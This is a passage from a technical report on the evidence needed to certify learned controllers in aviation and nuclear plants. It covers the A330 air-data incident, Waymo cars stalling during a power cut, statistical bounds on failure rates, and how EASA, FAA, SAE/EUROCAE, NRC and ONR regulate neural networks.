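No learned component was involved. The engineers who wrote the filter had not foreseen spikes with that timing. The algorithm still failed the way a fixed network does, on one particular pattern of inputs, and every aircraft with the same software had the same flaw.

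The Australian investigators found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and A340s. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁷ for a failure that seriously injures a few people. Those hours included almost no tests of the filter, because air data units hardly ever produce such spikes. Once a unit began to produce them, the average rate did not reflect the risk on that flight. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

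### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions across the affected area and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests at once that answers came late and the cars waited. By the company's count, its cars successfully got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

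The cars rely heavily on learned components, but on this account none of those components was clearly at fault. The cars evidently detected that the lights were out. The weak point was a fallback designed for occasional use. Suppose 500 cars each need a minute of help once in ten hours. That makes 50 requests an hour, which one person can just about answer. If a power cut makes every car ask once in ten minutes, there are 3,000 requests an hour, which take 50 people to answer. A staffing calculation that treated the cars' requests as independent would not have allowed for this surge.

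Stopping is usually safe for a single car. When many cars stop at once, they can block buses and fire engines, much as ten reactors that shut down together can endanger the electricity supply.

### What these records can support

The table shows the highest failure rate that is compatible with each record at 95% confidence, treating the hours as independent.

| Record | Experience | Highest compatible failure rate |
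|---|---|---|
| Chemical column, first trial | 840 hours, no failure reported | 1 in 280 hours |
| Chemical column, if a full year passed without failure | 8,760 hours | 1 in 2,900 hours |
| Nose-down fault on the A330 and A340 | 28 million hours, one failure | 1 in 6 million hours |

The least strict safety integrity level for continuous operation allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A single column would need 34 years of failure-free operation to support that rate. A hundred identical columns could provide the same evidence in about four months if they ran under a representative sample of conditions and did not all share the same weather.

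Supervision makes the evidence weaker still. If people correct a fraction c of a controller's dangerous errors before they cause harm, then n hours without an accident show only that the controller's own error rate is below about

3 / (n × (1 − c))

If the column's operators would have caught 99% of dangerous errors, its 840 hours without an accident would be compatible with a dangerous error every three hours. The remedy is to log every intervention and count it as a controller failure unless someone can show that it was unnecessary. If no interventions were logged, the limit for the controller alone is again 3/n.

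The people who run a trial choose its conditions. A test team can postpone a flight in fog, and an operator can switch a column back to manual control before a difficult change of product. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the inputs on which a learned component is most likely to fail. The record then supports a claim only about the conditions in which the component ran. A regulator could accept such a claim if the same restrictions applied and were enforced in service.

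Near misses would add a good deal of evidence if people recognised and reported them. The air data unit on the A330 had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, without pushing the nose down. If engineers had understood that event, they could have found the flaw in the filter two years before anyone was hurt. Near misses are harder to recognise with a learned component, because operation looks normal when the controller or the plant absorbs a wrong output. A recording would show TaxiNet's errors only if something else, such as accurate satellite positioning, had measured the aircraft's true position.

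Service experience is more useful for finding conditions that nobody had thought to test. The spikes and the dark traffic lights both exposed a weakness shared by a whole fleet, and engineers can now reproduce those conditions as often as they like. After the power cut, Waymo said it would update its cars to account for regional outages. Engineers can check that change much sooner by simulating outages than by waiting for the next one.

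## What aviation and nuclear regulators accept as evidence

Few learned controllers have run long enough for their service records to show that they meet a strict limit on failure rate, so regulators must judge them mostly on other evidence. Aviation regulators mainly examine how the developers built and checked the software. Nuclear regulators do this too, but for a digital protection system they may also make the applicant assume that the software has failed in every channel at once and show that the plant would still be safe. In late 2026, both groups of regulators were still working out how to apply these practices to neural networks.

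### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C sets objectives for software developers, and the number of objectives rises with the development assurance level, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. The developers break the aircraft's requirements down into software requirements, then into details precise enough to program from, and finally into code. They record the links between these stages in both directions, so that they can find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

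The developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Measuring coverage would have exposed the hidden maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, because tests of the software's normal function would not have run it.

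Code coverage is almost worthless as a measurement for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so one image is enough to run all of it. Counting branches helps little, since a handful of inputs might make each unit both active and inactive while covering hardly any of the combinations of active and inactive units.

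Requirements tracing also fails, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can still apply DO-178C to the program that runs the network, but they need something else for the weights.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has chosen to write general guidance before approving products. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show "at an adequate level of confidence" that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The developers have to document where the data came from, how they labelled and split the data, how they trained the network and how they converted it for the aircraft's computer. If they later change that computer, they have to work out which checks to repeat.

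EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Earlier EASA slides divide advanced automation into supervised and unsupervised kinds, and leave fully autonomous AI for later, if it proves acceptable at all.

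EASA's guidance covers more than the agency will initially approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that for now EASA accepts only networks trained by supervised learning before installation, and none at development assurance levels A or B. The runway-sign detector that only warns pilots could therefore qualify, but a version that helps steer an autonomous aircraft could not. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the agency to approve systems that warn of a runway overrun first, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

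#### The operating domain

In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to applicants, including "What are the boundaries of its intended operational domain?" Developers answer with a list of conditions and a range for each, such as rain up to a certain rate or the sun above a certain angle. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) of the German Aerospace Center interpret EASA's guidance as requiring complete coverage of this domain, with proof that it contains no critical gaps.

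This requirement could do more than any of EASA's others to expose a component like B, which fails only during leaks when one sensor is missing. If the list includes "sensor away for repair", the developers have to supply data for that condition, and the data reveal B's one-in-ten failure rate.

Combinations of conditions are hard to cover in testing. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen test approaches could include every pair of settings, such as low sun with wet tarmac. Covering every set of three would take at least 125 approaches, and in practice more, and a network might fail only when low sun, wet tarmac and faded paint occur together. The test would also need enough approaches with each combination to reveal intermittent failures. Someone has to decide which combinations matter, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance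 Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define the domain.

#### Generalisation bounds

Issue 02 also asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it. Such a bound limits how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. In the simplest version, training selects one network out of N possible ones. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every one of the N networks satisfies

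true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million 32-bit parameters is one of 2^(32,000,000) possible networks, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, the bound's square-root term is about 3.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 110 billion independent images. More refined bounds exist, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA acknowledges they are typically too loose for large networks.

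A separate test after training avoids the problem because the developers have by then settled on one network, so N is 1. With a million independent test images, the square root falls to about 0.0012 at 95% confidence. The June draft has one objective for a bound set in advance and another for checking generalisation afterwards.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes to meet the second objective by dividing each input into discrete steps and running the network on every possible combination. This is feasible for ACAS Xu but not for a camera. The exhaustive check finds every wrong output, which is more than EASA's wording requires. A generalisation bound limits only an average error rate, so the sign detector that fails in glare could satisfy even a tight one.

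#### Robustness and monitoring

EASA uses "robustness" to mean both that small changes to an input should not upset the output and that the system should behave acceptably in adverse conditions. Its September paper asks whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Small changes are easier to test, because a verifier or a search program can look around each test image for ones that upset the output. Adverse conditions such as glare are harder, because glare changes the whole image.

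After approval, EASA expects operators to detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. It also asks for recordings that investigators can use after an incident and that could help reveal near misses.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

An international committee wrote DO-178C, and American and European regulators each endorsed it. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, set up a committee to write a comparable standard for machine learning. Its draft, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, adds a cycle of data collection, training and checking before the usual software process.

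The draft is about as restricted as EASA's first approvals. According to slides from SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only supervised learning before installation and functions up to level C. There is no agreed standard for levels A and B, where a failure could kill people. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE also plans a report, due in mid-2027, on what reinforcement learning would require.

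The first edition of the standard does not cover information security, so a developer could satisfy all of it without considering an attacker who chooses inputs to make the network fail. An applicant can meet the FAA's probability targets without considering such an attacker either. The committee set up a subgroup on information security only in 2025, with a report planned for the end of 2026.

#### Whether a network may have a failure probability

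The committee keeps the traditional view that software has no failure rate. According to its slides, an installed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee treats only the hardware that runs the model as failing at random.

Yet the same slides describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A sign detector that meets Pai's limit on misses per image is "correct" in the committee's sense, even if it fails in glare. This makes the average error rate a pass mark instead of an entry in a fault tree, so an assessor has to check how the requirement was worded.

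The FAA is more willing to use statistics. In meetings with industry it listed six properties that applicants should measure:

- how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

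Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. That criticism seems fair, since a network with good training records can still have a range of inputs where it fails. But none of the six properties covers whether errors come in runs, or whether every aircraft in a fleet would make them at once.

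### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual products instead of general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it favours using existing certification methods wherever they work and moving in small steps from low-risk uses to more critical ones. The first approvals will cover only what it calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed after installation, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing. This limit suits the evidence, because statistical testing and proof both apply to one fixed network.

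An early case was a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm and is at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Being only one part of a larger system did not exempt the network from the usual requirements.

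The case shows that a network can be certified, but the conditions were favourable. The existing algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any test input, and a poor recommendation wastes fuel but doesn't endanger lives. A network that detects people on a runway has no such algorithm to be checked against, and its errors could be fatal.

For more critical functions, developers can use F3269, a practice for runtime assurance from ASTM International, another standards body. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes an architecture with the same parts as a simplex design. The trusted parts need the rigour that the hazard requires, while the complex function can have less.

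This may conflict with EASA's approach. EASA, like the FAA in the Collins case, gives a network no credit merely for being part of a larger system. It requires the full rigour of the level the designers assigned to the network, so the timing of that assignment matters a great deal. If the designers can first show that a level A monitor prevents the accident, they might assign level C to the network from the start, as aircraft guidelines already allow for conventional channels.

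### Safety classes and layers of defence in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also grade equipment by its importance to safety. Britain and much of Europe use three classes and put reactor shutdown systems in the highest. For that class, ONR expects failure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per demand. The United States uses only two categories, safety-related and non-safety-related. The controllers that run a reactor from moment to moment usually fall outside the top class, because a separate system can shut down the reactor if they fail.

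This separation is part of defence in depth, the principle that several layers of protection should stand between a fault and a release of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes four layers in a plant's instruments and controls. The control system keeps the plant within its normal range, one protection system shuts the reactor down, another starts the emergency cooling, and the operators have displays and manual controls.

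A learned component in the first layer faces the least demanding requirements. The applicant has to show that it can't interfere with the protection systems and that the plant's accident analysis already covers anything its worst commands could cause. The auxiliary rod at Purdue kept a learned controller within such a limit. This is harder to show when one network replaces the separate controllers of several valves, because it can move them all wrongly at once. US operators can make many changes without the NRC's prior approval, but they need it for any change that could cause a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed.

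### Assuming that every channel has failed

A digital protection system typically has several channels, which often run the same software. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy for the case where an error in that software disables all of them. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant must show that the plant can cope if the shared software fails during the event. If the failure could disable a safety function, a different system must perform that function or another one that gives adequate protection. The applicant must also document why this backup is unlikely to fail from the same cause. Operators must have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the computers.

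Suppose four channels use copies of one network to recognise a loss of cooling water. The applicant assumes that none of them responds and calculates what happens next. A hard-wired pressure switch might still shut the reactor down, or an operator might have half an hour to do it. For events expected during the plant's lifetime, the resulting radiation dose must stay below a tenth of the limit used for choosing reactor sites, while the dose from rarer accidents may reach the full limit.

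The calculation does not include a failure probability for the software. Its result is the same whether the network is wrong on one demand in a billion or on all of them, and whether it is wrong for 1.2 seconds or for the whole accident. This amounts to setting A to 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's product bound, as one would for an attacker who chooses the exact input.

The policy is less strict in other respects. Because the NRC considers an accident combined with a software failure very unlikely, the applicant may use realistic assumptions instead of the cautious ones that accident analysis normally requires. The backup need not be safety-grade equipment if its quality is good enough for the job. Assuming that the network does nothing is also simpler than finding the worst thing it could do. Cases where the network starts the emergency cooling at the wrong moment, or starts only half of it,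 need a separate analysis.

#### When there is no diverse backup

NRC guidance allows an applicant to use testing to rule out a shared software failure if the device is simple enough to test completely. Whether a network without memory can be tested completely depends on the number of possible inputs. Two sensors that each report one of 4,096 values give 16.8 million combinations, which a computer can test in under five hours at one millisecond per test. Four such sensors give 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take one computer 8,900 years, or 10,000 computers nearly eleven months. The applicant also needs the right answer for each combination, and a formula that gives those answers may make the network unnecessary.

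In 2023 the NRC's commissioners widened the policy. An applicant can now use the plant's risk model to show that a shared failure contributes little to the overall risk, and can then propose measures other than a diverse backup. If the applicant sets the failure's probability to 1 in the risk model, the network's error rate still doesn't affect the result. An applicant who uses a lower figure has to justify it, which again raises questions about the operational profile, independent tests and attackers. A regulator who accepted 10⁻³ because the network made no errors in a test would be relying on the kind of average that the 1993 policy avoided.

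### Limits on reliability claims

European nuclear regulators are more used to discussing probabilities for software, as at Sizewell B, but they limit how low the claimed probabilities may go. A common position on safety-critical software, published by a group of mostly European regulators and their technical advisers, advises extreme caution towards any claim that a single software-based system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Failure-free testing becomes laborious at roughly that level.

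The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects evidence of excellent development, so testing alone is not enough. A neural network could pass the same statistical tests as conventional software and still provide little of this evidence, because the standards for the most important nuclear software assume that people wrote it from requirements and that other people can read it.

In their 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, British and US regulators sort possible uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. They recommend building on existing safety principles but do not settle how much could be claimed for such a network. For a protection system, those principles call for diversity, separation and a backup that doesn't depend on the AI. ONR has also worked through trial applications with the Environment Agency, on checking the condition of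 plant structures and on robots that handle nuclear material, but neither involved controlling or protecting a reactor.

#### Assistants for plant staff

Most AI in American nuclear plants falls outside these rules. Many plants now use it to search documents, sort reports of equipment problems and draft paperwork. Staff at Diablo Canyon in California, for instance, search the plant's records with a language-model tool. Such tools don't send commands to equipment, and an error affects the plant only if someone acts on it. Their wide use therefore doesn't show that regulators accept neural networks in control or protection.

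An AI assistant can still cause failures that occur together. If it gives the wrong setting for a type of valve, technicians may apply that setting to the valves in all four channels. The policy on shared software failures would not catch this, because the protection system's software is working correctly. Preventing it would depend on the usual defences against human error, such as having a second person check the setting against the original document and prohibiting technicians from servicing every channel on the same day.

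### The same failures under both practices

The table compares what the two industries demand for each kind of failure. The nuclear column describes US practice for protection systems.

| Kind of failure | Aviation | Nuclear protection |
|---|---|---|
| On particular inputs | Data and tests that cover the declared operating domain | Tests and design review, plus a backup in case they miss something |
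| In every copy at once | Copies count as one item, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe | Assume that all copies fail and show that the plant copes |
| On inputs that somebody chooses | Robustness to small changes, and a separate security assessment | Restricted access to the digital systems, plus the same backup |

The aviation approach depends most on the list of conditions. If the sign detector's developers leave out glare, nothing else in the process is sure to reveal that the detector performs poorly in it. For catastrophic failures, the FAA's rule on single failures gives much the same protection as the nuclear policy, but EASA and the joint standard don't yet allow networks in functions that critical. They do allow them at levels C and D, where an applicant doesn't have to show that the aircraft would be safe if the network were always wrong.

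Nuclear assessors have to judge whether the backup is different enough. NRC guidance considers differences in design, equipment, function, signals, software and the people involved. A second network with its own training data would count as different in several of these ways. But in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, using different views reduced coinciding errors much more than using separate training data did, so assessors of neural networks should give more weight to different signals than to different software. Aviation has no settled answer either, and EUROCAE lists its guidance on common errors in aircraft designs as still in preparation.

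Neither industry requires applicants to search for inputs that make a network fail, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo. Both put most of their effort into keeping attackers away from the computers. This protects a reactor's enclosed sensors better than an aircraft's camera, so aviation needs such a search more. Yet aviation's requirements are weaker, because its standard on AI security is still unwritten.

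### Complaints about cost

Bezzecchi and colleagues work for companies that would have to pay for certification. They warn that if the FAA and EASA keep separate processes, applicants may have to certify everything twice, and that the expense would probably rule out machine learning. They want both regulators to adopt the joint standard and recognise each other's findings. A shared standard would save paperwork, but if the FAA is right that the standard's emphasis on process is a weakness, both regulators would be adopting that weakness.

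EUROCAE reports that start-ups, especially drone makers, find DO-178C dense and hard to turn into engineering work, and that the standard has no level between C and D for software that needs one. Another EUROCAE group is drafting a lighter standard for lower-risk aircraft, which is also meant to address AI. Networks may get most of their early flying hours on these aircraft, but a record from small drones would apply to an airliner only if the inputs were similar.

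US nuclear operators long complained that the 1993 policy on diverse backups made it harder to replace ageing analogue equipment, since a second system costs money to design, test and maintain, and can shut the plant down by mistake. The 2023 change partly addresses this complaint for conventional software, whose developers can cite a readable design and years of service as evidence. An operator who wanted to omit the backup for a neural network would have much less evidence to offer. A hard-wired backup may even be cheaper in that case, because the operator can make a short case for a pressure switch instead of a long one for the network's error rate.
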